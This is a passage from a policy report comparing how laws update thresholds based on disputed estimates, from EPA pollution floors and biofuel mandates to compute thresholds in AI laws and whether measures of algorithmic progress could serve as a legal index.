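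Environmental groups argued that this was no longer an average in any ordinary sense. EPA replied that plants must comply every day, so a limit at the plain average would put even the best of them in violation about half the time. In 2013 the court asked EPA to explain the method better. It accepted the explanation in a 2016 case about industrial boilers, but ordered EPA to redo limits for which the agency had excluded some low-emitting boilers.

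EPA sets the floor once for each industry, through notice and comment, and does not index it. EPA reviews the limits at least every eight years, but the D.C. Circuit has held that it need not recalculate the floor in those reviews, so the limit does not tighten automatically when the best plants improve.

Despite the lawsuits, this standard has probably done more of what Congress wanted than any of the other four. Before 1990, EPA had to decide what level of each toxic pollutant was safe, and in 20 years it had regulated only seven. Proving what was safe was much harder than calculating what the best plants achieve, though that calculation is contentious too. By 2004, EPA had issued 96 standards covering 174 types of industrial source, which it expected to cut toxic emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year.

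The 2012 limits for power plants show that a standard can work while it is still disputed. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered costs before deciding whether to regulate these plants. The limits stayed in force, and most plants had already had to comply. EPA estimated that power plants' mercury emissions fell by 86 percent between 2010 and 2017. The limits were not the only cause, because cheap natural gas was closing coal plants in the same years.

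Delay was harmful too. EPA decided in 2000 that it should regulate mercury from power plants, tried a weaker approach that the court struck down in 2008, and did not issue these limits until more than a decade after its original decision.

### Projecting a fuel that nobody was making

Congress also used the Clean Air Act to create demand for biofuel. Amendments in 2005 and 2007 required refiners and importers to sell a growing volume of renewable fuel. Part of it had to be cellulosic biofuel, which is made from material such as switchgrass and farm waste. No one produced this fuel commercially in 2007.

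Congress expected that production might fall short, so it provided a way to lower the requirement. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, estimates the coming year's production, and EPA makes its own projection "based on" that estimate by November 30. If the projection is below the volume in the statute, EPA must reduce the requirement to the projected volume, but this process requires a new projection and a new rule every year.

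The table compares the volumes in millions of gallons. Congress set its volumes in ethanol-equivalent gallons, which differ slightly from the gallons used in the projections.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in the statute | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA's estimate | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | About 0.02 |

The two agencies looked at the same plants but made different assumptions. EIA assumed a commercial plant would run at 25 percent of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied on the opening dates the owners gave. For a plant with a capacity of 20 million gallons a year that was due to open in April, EIA's assumption gives 5 million gallons for the year, while the owner's date allows up to 15 million.

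The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued over the 2012 projection. Judge Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that EPA could depart from EIA's estimate and use the owners' information, provided it was suitably cautious. But EPA had said it wanted its projection to promote growth in the industry. The court held that a projection must "take neutral aim at accuracy", and it struck down the 2012 figure because EPA had deliberately favored overestimates.

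EPA argued that regulators often set demanding standards to force an industry to innovate. The court replied that those standards put pressure on companies that can innovate, whereas here the refiners had to buy a fuel that other companies had to work out how to make. Williams summarized EPA's message to the producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." For 2011, refiners had to spend roughly $7 million on government credits in place of fuel that did not exist.

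Neutral aim is stricter than it sounds and harder to test. The court described a method as biased if its possible overestimates, weighted by their likelihood, outweigh its possible underestimates. Suppose a new industry has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing next year and a 20 percent chance of producing 10 million gallons. The neutral projection is 2 million gallons, which is certain to be wrong and will usually be too high. Two years of zero production therefore did not prove that EPA was biased, but EPA lost because it had announced the bias in its own rule.

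The court also let the oil companies challenge a method that EPA had first used a year earlier, although the deadline for challenging the earlier rule had passed. It reasoned that a forecasting method can look less reasonable each time it fails. This is sensible, but it means a disputed forecast is never finally settled. EPA projected 6 million gallons for 2013 and later cut the figure to about 0.8 million, the amount actually produced.

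Refiners also challenged the 2013 standards as a whole, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in an opinion by Judge Rogers (2014). By 2024 the court had decided challenges to the requirements for every year from 2010 to 2019 (D.C. Circuit 2024). It observed that EPA's reductions "almost invariably trigger litigation", because biofuel producers find them too large and oil companies find them too small. The producers have sometimes won, as in 2017, when the court rejected part of EPA's reduction in the total volume for 2016.

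The safety valve protected refiners from the volumes in the statute, which would have been impossible to meet, but the larger goal of creating a cellulosic fuel industry mostly failed. Congress had called for 16 billion gallons in 2022, and EPA required 630 million. Companies expected to supply most of that as gas from landfills and similar sources.

### Automatic cuts from a deficit forecast

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 was meant to eliminate the federal deficit by lowering the maximum allowed each year, from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the maximum, the law automatically cut most programs, with half of the cuts falling on defense.

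The cuts therefore depended on a forecast. The president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and averaged their figures where they disagreed. They sent the result to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, who reviewed it and decided on the cuts. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma sued, as did a union whose retired members had lost an automatic cost-of-living increase under the act. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for them 7–2. Five of the justices held that Congress cannot give the power to carry out a law to an official it can remove, such as the Comptroller General.

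The act's defenders argued that the Comptroller General's work was essentially mechanical. The majority disagreed, because the job required interpreting the act and judging the economic facts that determined the cuts. If the calculation had been mechanical, it would have mattered much less who did it. Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the majority exaggerated the danger, since Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for specified reasons and by passing a law that the president could veto.

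The act had a fallback for this outcome, under which Congress itself would vote on the cuts. Congress used it within weeks to confirm the $11.7 billion in cuts that the invalid process had already made for 1986. In 1987, Congress solved the constitutional problem by giving the final estimate to the president's budget office. It also postponed the target date for a balanced budget to 1993.

That left the forecast to an administration that wanted to avoid the cuts. The cuts depended on the deficit expected around the start of the fiscal year, and a higher actual deficit did not trigger them, so an optimistic forecast had no penalty. The maximum deficit allowed for fiscal 1990 was $100 billion, and the actual deficit was about $221 billion. A weakening economy and the rescue of failed savings banks explain much of the gap, and an honest forecaster could have missed both. In 1990 Congress replaced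 the deficit limits with limits on spending, which it could control more directly than the deficit.

### Doctors' pay and the Sustainable Growth Rate

In 1997 Congress tied what Medicare pays doctors to a spending target called the Sustainable Growth Rate. The agency that runs Medicare calculated how fast spending on doctors' services could grow:

target growth = (1 + fee inflation) × (1 + enrollment growth) × (1 + real GDP growth per person) × (1 + effect of new laws) − 1

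If spending exceeded the target, the formula reduced the following year's fees. The adjustment combined the latest year's gap with the gap that had built up since 1996:

adjustment = 0.75 × (target − actual) ÷ actual + 0.33 × (total target − total actual) ÷ (actual × (1 + next year's target growth))

Suppose the target is $80 billion, doctors bill $88 billion, and total spending since 1996 is $20 billion over target. If the target grows by 3 percent the next year, the adjustment is about −14 percent. The law limited the adjustment to −7 percent and combined it with an increase for doctors' rising costs. If costs rose by 2 percent, fees would fall by about 5 percent (1.02 × 0.93 ≈ 0.95).

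Several of these inputs required judgment. Nobody can observe how much a new law changed spending on doctors. The agency also had to decide what counted as a doctor's service, and for years it included drugs that doctors administer in their offices. The cost of these drugs was growing fast, and doctors did not set it. The agency removed the drugs from the calculation in 2010.

The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002, partly because the agency had relied on poor estimates for 1998 and 1999 and believed it had no power to correct them. Another cut of about 4 percent was due in 2003, but Congress authorized the corrections that February, and fees rose 1.6 percent instead.

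The formula also had a flaw that better estimates could not fix. It penalized all doctors for their combined spending, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income and still received the same cut as everyone else. Each doctor therefore had a reason to provide more care.

After 2002, Congress never let another full cut to Medicare's physician fees stand. By the usual count, it passed 17 laws to override the formula, often for a year or less, and several times it acted after a deadline had passed. Many of these laws left the formula unchanged, so the canceled cuts accumulated. The cut due in April 2015 was 21 percent. Congress repealed the formula that month in a law estimated to cost $141 billion over ten years.

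The formula did have some effect. Medicare's basic payment rate fell from $36.79 in 2003 to $35.82 in 2014, while consumer prices rose by 29 percent. Doctors, relieved to escape large cuts, had little room to demand large increases, and Congress often paid for its overrides by cutting other health spending. But Congress had designed the formula as an automatic control, and in practice it worked as a threat in bargaining.

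### Where the disputes went

| Quantity | Who estimated it | Adjustment | Who could challenge it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed | Commerce and other agencies | New rule each time | Mainly Congress | Seven increases from 1994 to 2002, then a new metric |
| Best-performing 12 percent | EPA | One rule per industry | Companies and environmental groups, in court | Several standards struck down, but large cuts in pollution |
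| Cellulosic biofuel | EIA, then EPA | New rule each year | Oil and biofuel companies, in court | Lawsuits over every year from 2010 to 2019 |
| Federal deficit | Two budget offices, later one | Automatic | People who lost benefits, in court | Struck down in 1986, abandoned in 1990 |
| Spending on doctors | Medicare agency | Automatic | Congress | 17 overrides, then repeal |

Disputes continued even where Congress limited lawsuits. Congress largely exempted export controls from ordinary court challenges, and it barred lawsuits over the main steps in setting Medicare's payment rate. Computer companies lobbied the administration instead, and doctors lobbied Congress. Both groups won more consistently than the companies that sued EPA, without having to persuade a judge that the official estimate was wrong.

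Congress abandoned both of the automatic formulas, but that does not establish that a disputed number should never adjust a law automatically. The formulas required cuts that few politicians wanted, and Congress might have overridden them even if every economist had agreed on the numbers. The judges' pay raises that Congress blocked in the 1990s were based on a sound published statistic. The disputed numbers did add an easy excuse, because a forecast can always improve before a deadline.

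The pollution floor had two advantages over the rest. EPA started from measurements of existing plants, so the parties argued about how to rank and average real results rather than about the future. EPA also had to win the argument only once for each industry, and the limit then stayed the same while companies installed the equipment. The biofuel rule required a new forecast every year, and each one gave both sides another chance to sue.

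## How do AI laws update their compute thresholds?

No law in force appears to adjust a FLOP threshold automatically. The EU and California set fixed numbers and ask officials to reconsider them, and New York will do the same when its law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the number to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26. Two earlier American measures came closer to indexing, but California's governor vetoed one and the Trump administration rescinded the other.

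### The EU's power to amend 10^25

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must do this through "delegated acts", which are regulations that the EU's legislature has authorized it to issue. The threshold had not changed in the official text dated July 27, 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

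"Shall" suggests a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no schedule for checking. Its two examples of relevant developments are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

The EU's standard for "high impact capabilities" updates automatically. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. The act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and that threshold does not rise automatically. If the leading models used 10^27 FLOP and a new company trained one with 2 × 10^25, the law would presume that the company's model poses systemic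 risk, even if it was well behind the leaders.

Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, the company can contest this by trying to show from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. These individual decisions limit the damage from an outdated threshold, but the more outdated it becomes, the more of them the Commission has to make.

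Changing the threshold itself takes longer. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold for five years from August 1, 2024, and automatically extends it for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must still adopt a delegated act each time it changes the threshold.

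The guidelines also contain a FLOP threshold that adjusts automatically. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The threshold depends on the original model's training compute, not on progress over time, and the guidelines are not binding law.

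### Yearly reviews in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on "whether and how to update" these definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

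The statute requires the department to consider technical progress, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives as the main purpose of the review. The department must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether California could adopt a federal definition instead. The review changes the threshold only if the legislature then passes a bill.

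An earlier draft of the bill, from July 2025, went further by letting the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, so that it "remains responsive to technological advancements" (California Assembly analysis, 2025). By September the bill's supporters had removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly (2025) analysis. Those concerns are understandable, since a single official could have extended the law to new companies without a vote.

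The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. From 2028, the act requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to publish a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office may also adopt rules to implement the law, but it probably can't use them to change the threshold, because the number is in the statute and the rulemaking clause doesn't mention it.

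New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute, which the earlier version used, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The revenue cutoff is $500 million, as in California, and neither state indexes it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A good price index was available, so the lack of one can't be why the states left the cutoff fixed.

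### SB 1047's inflation adjustment

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have indexed a dollar amount. The bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. From 2026, the dollar amount would have been "adjusted annually for inflation" using California's consumer price index and rounded to the nearest $100.

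The falling price of computing would have mattered much more than inflation. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at first, and the price of computing then falls by 30 percent a year. After three years, the same training run costs $34.3 million. With 3 percent inflation, the cost threshold has risen to $109.3 million, so the amount of computation needed to reach it is

10^26 × 109.3 ÷ 34.3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^26

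Without the inflation clause, the answer would be about 2.9 × 10^26. Most of the increase comes from stating the threshold as a cost at current market prices, so it follows the price of computing even without an indexing clause. But no agency published that price for this purpose, and each developer would have made its own reasonable estimate of the cost.

SB 1047 would have let officials change its FLOP threshold. Committee amendments would have allowed a new state body to update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final bill gave this job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would have reset the number every year. It would have considered how much computation dangerous models had used and what thresholds other governments had adopted. If the agency missed the first deadline, 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until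 it acted.

However, the agency could not change the $100 million figure, and a model had to pass both tests to be covered. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering the FLOP figure would have had no effect, because any model it added would have cost too little to be covered. Algorithmic progress makes capable models cheaper to train, so the cost test would have exempted some of the models that a lower FLOP figure was meant to cover. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that smaller and specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

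### The Diffusion Rule's comparison with open models

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The requirement would have applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open model, whose weights anyone could download. Restricting exports of a weaker model would achieve little if foreign governments could get a better one for free.

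Suppose "powerful" means trained with more computation, and the strongest open model used 5 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would then need no license. If someone published the weights of a model trained with 10^27 operations, every closed model below that level would become exempt immediately, without a decision by the department.

The exemption would only have grown, because nobody can reliably withdraw weights once people have copied them. It also let private companies, including foreign ones, loosen an American export control by publishing a strong model. That follows from the rule's logic, since publication does make the control less useful. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and test results might rank two models in the opposite order from their training compute, so an exporter and the government could disagree about which closed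 models were exempt.

This part of the rule would have made no difference at first, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

### Federal proposals

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the 10^26 threshold and the bill's cutoffs for companies' revenue and AI spending, and would have to review the numbers at least every two years and publish the conclusion and the reasons for it. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

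The Under Secretary was to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The bill listed algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on companies as factors to consider. But the Under Secretary could only raise a threshold, not lower it. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it, even though the instructions call for that. Congress also kept merger filing fees from falling, but that limit rarely matters because prices seldom fall for long. It matters more for compute, where the main technical argument is for lowering the threshold.

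*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) calls this rulemaking authority "narrow." The bill's sponsors may have written it this way because a power that can only relieve companies of duties is easier to get through Congress than one that can add them.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. These are all agency decisions, and Hashim and colleagues describe no formula in any of the bills, but they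 do not discuss how each bill would change which models it covers.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the department's center for AI standards and testing, require companies to obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a limit, CAISI would have to choose a measure of capability and a starting date, much as an indexed threshold needs an index and a base period.

A 2025 Senate bill on AI risk evaluation, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would leave more control with Congress. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the bill's 10^26 definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This procedure has little advantage over an ordinary amendment, since both houses would have to vote either way.

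### The clauses compared

| Text | What moves | Who moves it | On what evidence | How often | Moves without a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 FLOP presumption | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State of the art | "When necessary" | Not the number, only the capability standard behind it |
| SB 53, in force | Definitions, including 10^26 | Legislature, after a department's advice | Technology, research, standards | Yearly review | No |
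| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Any part of the law | Legislature, after an office's report | Incidents and other developments | Yearly report from 2028 | No |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Training cost | Formula | California consumer prices | Yearly | Yes |
| SB 1047, vetoed | FLOP figure | State agency | Dangerous models, other laws | Yearly from 2027 | No |
| Diffusion Rule, rescinded | Which closed models need a license | Anyone who publishes a stronger open model | Comparison of models | At any time | Yes |
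| 2025 Senate bill | 10^26 definition | Congress, after the Energy Secretary's proposal | Secretary's judgment | No automatic change | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | FLOP, revenue and spending cutoffs, upward only | Under Secretary, by rule | Efficiency, costs, inflation, effect on companies | Review at least every two years | No |

The automatic element in SB 1047 indexed a dollar amount, for which a published statistic exists, and the one in the Diffusion Rule compared models with one another. Neither applied a growth rate to a FLOP figure.

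### Review or formula

The usual argument for review is that AI changes in ways a drafter can't anticipate. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine the EU's threshold: greater efficiency, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error). A formula based on the efficiency of ordinary training would adjust for greater efficiency but could miss the other two. An official reviewing the threshold could notice that distillation had made small models dangerous and change the test itself.

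Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case about safety standards. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary on the July version, praises the bill for licensing independent organizations to assess companies instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". But a company needs to know whether the law covers it before anyone can assess it, so predictability matters more for a coverage threshold than for safety standards, and a formula is more predictable.

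A formula also requires agreement on whether the threshold should rise or fall, and people disagree. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October 2026 to a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold, saying that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the prices in the SB 1047 example, 10^25 operations would cost $10 million at first and $3.4 million three years later, so many more companies could afford them. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would answer that the law should keep covering those companies because the capabilities have become cheaper. Statisticians can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the threshold is for.

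Critics of review say it comes late or not at all. LexisNexis describes the Commission as under-resourced for the work, and the EU's threshold hasn't changed since legislators set it in the 2024 act. The Labor Department's "temporary" overtime thresholds of 1975 lasted 29 years. A yearly report keeps the issue from being forgotten but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as Congress's response to Medicare's funding warnings showed.

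Even a review that happens on time can be slow compared with AI progress. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the first review might come after two years. If the new rule then took a year to write and another 180 days to take effect, the threshold would be about three and a half years old when it changed. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would be about 128 times as large by then (4^3.5). The Under Secretary could act sooner, but the bill would not require it.

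## Could a measure of algorithmic progress serve as a legal index?

A formula would avoid the delays of an official review, but someone has to produce the index it uses. For a threshold meant to keep covering models of the same capability, the obvious index is a measure of algorithmic progress. Researchers have estimated the rate of this progress many times since 2024, and their central estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

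### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most later work refers back to a study of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected each model's size, its amount of training text and a score for how well it predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. Prediction error falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text:

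error = A ÷ (model size)^α + B ÷ (amount of text)^β

The researchers let size and text each count for more the later a model appeared, by a constant percentage a year. They then fitted the equation to all the models to separate the improvement that came from size and text from the improvement that came with the date alone. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the improvement that came with the date alone.

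Training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by amount of text, so savings in the two combine:

compute halving time = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ size halving time + 1 ÷ text halving time)

In a hypothetical example, if better methods halve the required model size every 24 months and the required amount of text every 12 months, the required computation halves every 8 months.

That is close to the actual result. The preferred version of the equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract rounds these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

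Anson Ho, the first author, later surveyed the field for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. His survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes a simpler method. A researcher picks a test score, records the least training compute any model has used to reach it by each date, and fits a line. If one model reached the score with 10^25 FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10^24, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so each line depends on a handful of points, and some lines have implied progress of 30,000-fold a year.

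### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements, rather than relying on old results, and measured how much computation each improvement saved. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. By contrast, the rate in the 2024 study implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

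Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget, the gain could be only 20-fold. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, from very cheap runs to runs of 10^23 FLOP.

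Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* recalculates the halving time for a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP and gets about 13 months instead of 8. Almost all of that progress comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

An efficiency gain that depends on scale is awkward to use as a legal index. GNP growth is the same number for mergers of every size, but the efficiency gain differs between compute thresholds and changes as a threshold falls. A law that applied the 29-fold gain to models in the range where the real gain was 7.9-fold would set its cutoff nearly four times too low.

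Other researchers have inferred efficiency from prices or test scores. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The fall is about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and counting only open models, to limit the effects of competition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. For two families of LLaMA models, it estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell fourfold and fivefold a year, with uncertainty intervals from 1 or 2 up to 10.

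Two estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Epoch AI's survey cautions that the guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines estimates of training compute with scores on a benchmark index and gets a halving time of two months.

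The table applies each central estimate to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for three years.

| Estimate | Based on | Reduction per year | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
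| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 4- to 5-fold | 8.0 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | Judgment after a survey | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | Least compute at each score | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last threshold would be useless as law. A single A100 chip at its rated speed would reach it in about 17 days.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different models. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the first model to reach a score is inefficient, the next model to reach it appears to show dramatic progress.

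*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, at any one time, the computation developers need for the same capability varies by up to 61-fold because of their own techniques. Progress shared by the whole industry came to only 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers. The 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

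Measured progress also depends on the choice of test, since predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article is a different task from solving a programming problem. Developers can train toward popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than users would find it. Newer models also learn from better data, some of it written by larger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate an earlier, larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Whoever trains the small model does save compute, but only because someone has already trained the large one.

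The 2024 study leaves out post-training. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The longer reasoning also uses much more compute for each answer. An index that counted the whole gain as training efficiency would fall sharply, even though part of the computation had only moved from training to use.

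*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that seem to agree on halving times of 6 to 8 months. One measures text prediction, another infers efficiency from prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Their agreement is some evidence that progress is fast, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate.

### Three years of indexing

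The indexing formula itself would be simple:

new threshold = original threshold × (1/2)^(months elapsed ÷ halving time)

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that halved every 5 months would fall to 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP after 36 months. With a halving time of 8 months it would fall to 4.4 × 10^24, and with 14 months to 1.7 × 10^25. The highest result is 25 times the lowest, although all three halving times fall within the 2024 study's rounded interval.

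Revisions to the GNP figures used to index the merger thresholds are much smaller, at about 0.2 to 3 percent. If GNP were as uncertain as algorithmic progress, the 2026 merger threshold of $133.9 million could be anywhere from about $27 million to $670 million.

A legislature could name one publisher and use its central estimate, since a formula needs only one number. But the estimate would still be uncertain, and the publisher's revisions would change the threshold. Suppose the publisher revised the halving time from 8.4 months to 7.8, the difference between the preferred version of the 2024 equation and the median of the ten best. That change is far smaller than the estimate's margin of error, yet it would lower the threshold after three years by 20 percent, from 5.1 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24. It would lower the threshold after ten years by more than half.

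The law would need to specify a base algorithm as well as a base period. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, trained with more computation every year. The efficiency advantage of these same models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers. Three years of indexing would therefore lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 2.3 × 10^25 if LSTMs were the base, and leave it unchanged if ordinary transformers were.

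### Seven tests of an index

Besides being accurate, a statistic used for a legal threshold needs an agreed definition, an independent publisher, a fixed method, small revisions, a short lag, resistance to manipulation and continuity. GNP meets these seven requirements well enough for merger law.

Algorithmic progress has no agreed definition. Researchers disagree about whether it includes better data and post-training, and Epoch AI suggests that the term may be wrong if most of the gains come from data.

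Epoch AI is the closest thing to an independent publisher. It releases its data and much of its code, but no law requires it to continue. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, paid for the 2025 benchmark study, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The paper discloses these ties, and they don't make the results wrong, but a company whose competitors had just fallen under a threshold would raise them in court.

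No fixed method exists either. Ho and colleagues preferred one version of their equation to another that predicted very slightly better, because the first was simpler and gave a single rate for all the texts. That was a reasonable scientific choice, but a statistical agency would have to justify it to everyone it affected. Writing one equation into law would prevent such disputes until developers adopted a design that the equation didn't fit.

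Faster publication would not fix the lag, because an annual adjustment needs last year's growth and these methods estimate an average over many years. Ho and colleagues warn that their model cannot reliably measure progress over shorter periods. Even when they split eleven years of data into two periods, they could not rule out a modest acceleration.

Developers could manipulate such an index fairly easily, without falsifying anything, because they choose which figures to publish. A company that wanted to stay below a falling threshold could keep its most efficient training run secret, so that measured progress looked slower. A larger company that the law already covered might publish its most efficient run, so that the threshold would fall and cover its smaller rivals too.

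The continuity of a measure of algorithmic progress is doubtful because most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to Ho and colleagues (2025). Researchers then have to switch to harder tests and estimate how scores on the old and new tests compare. Even the Department of Agriculture stopped publishing farm wage data that another department needed by law, and a voluntary project is less certain to continue.

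### What Anthropic showed METR

AI developers hold the best data on algorithmic progress. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they saw internal data on each stage of training and the computation it used, as well as the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

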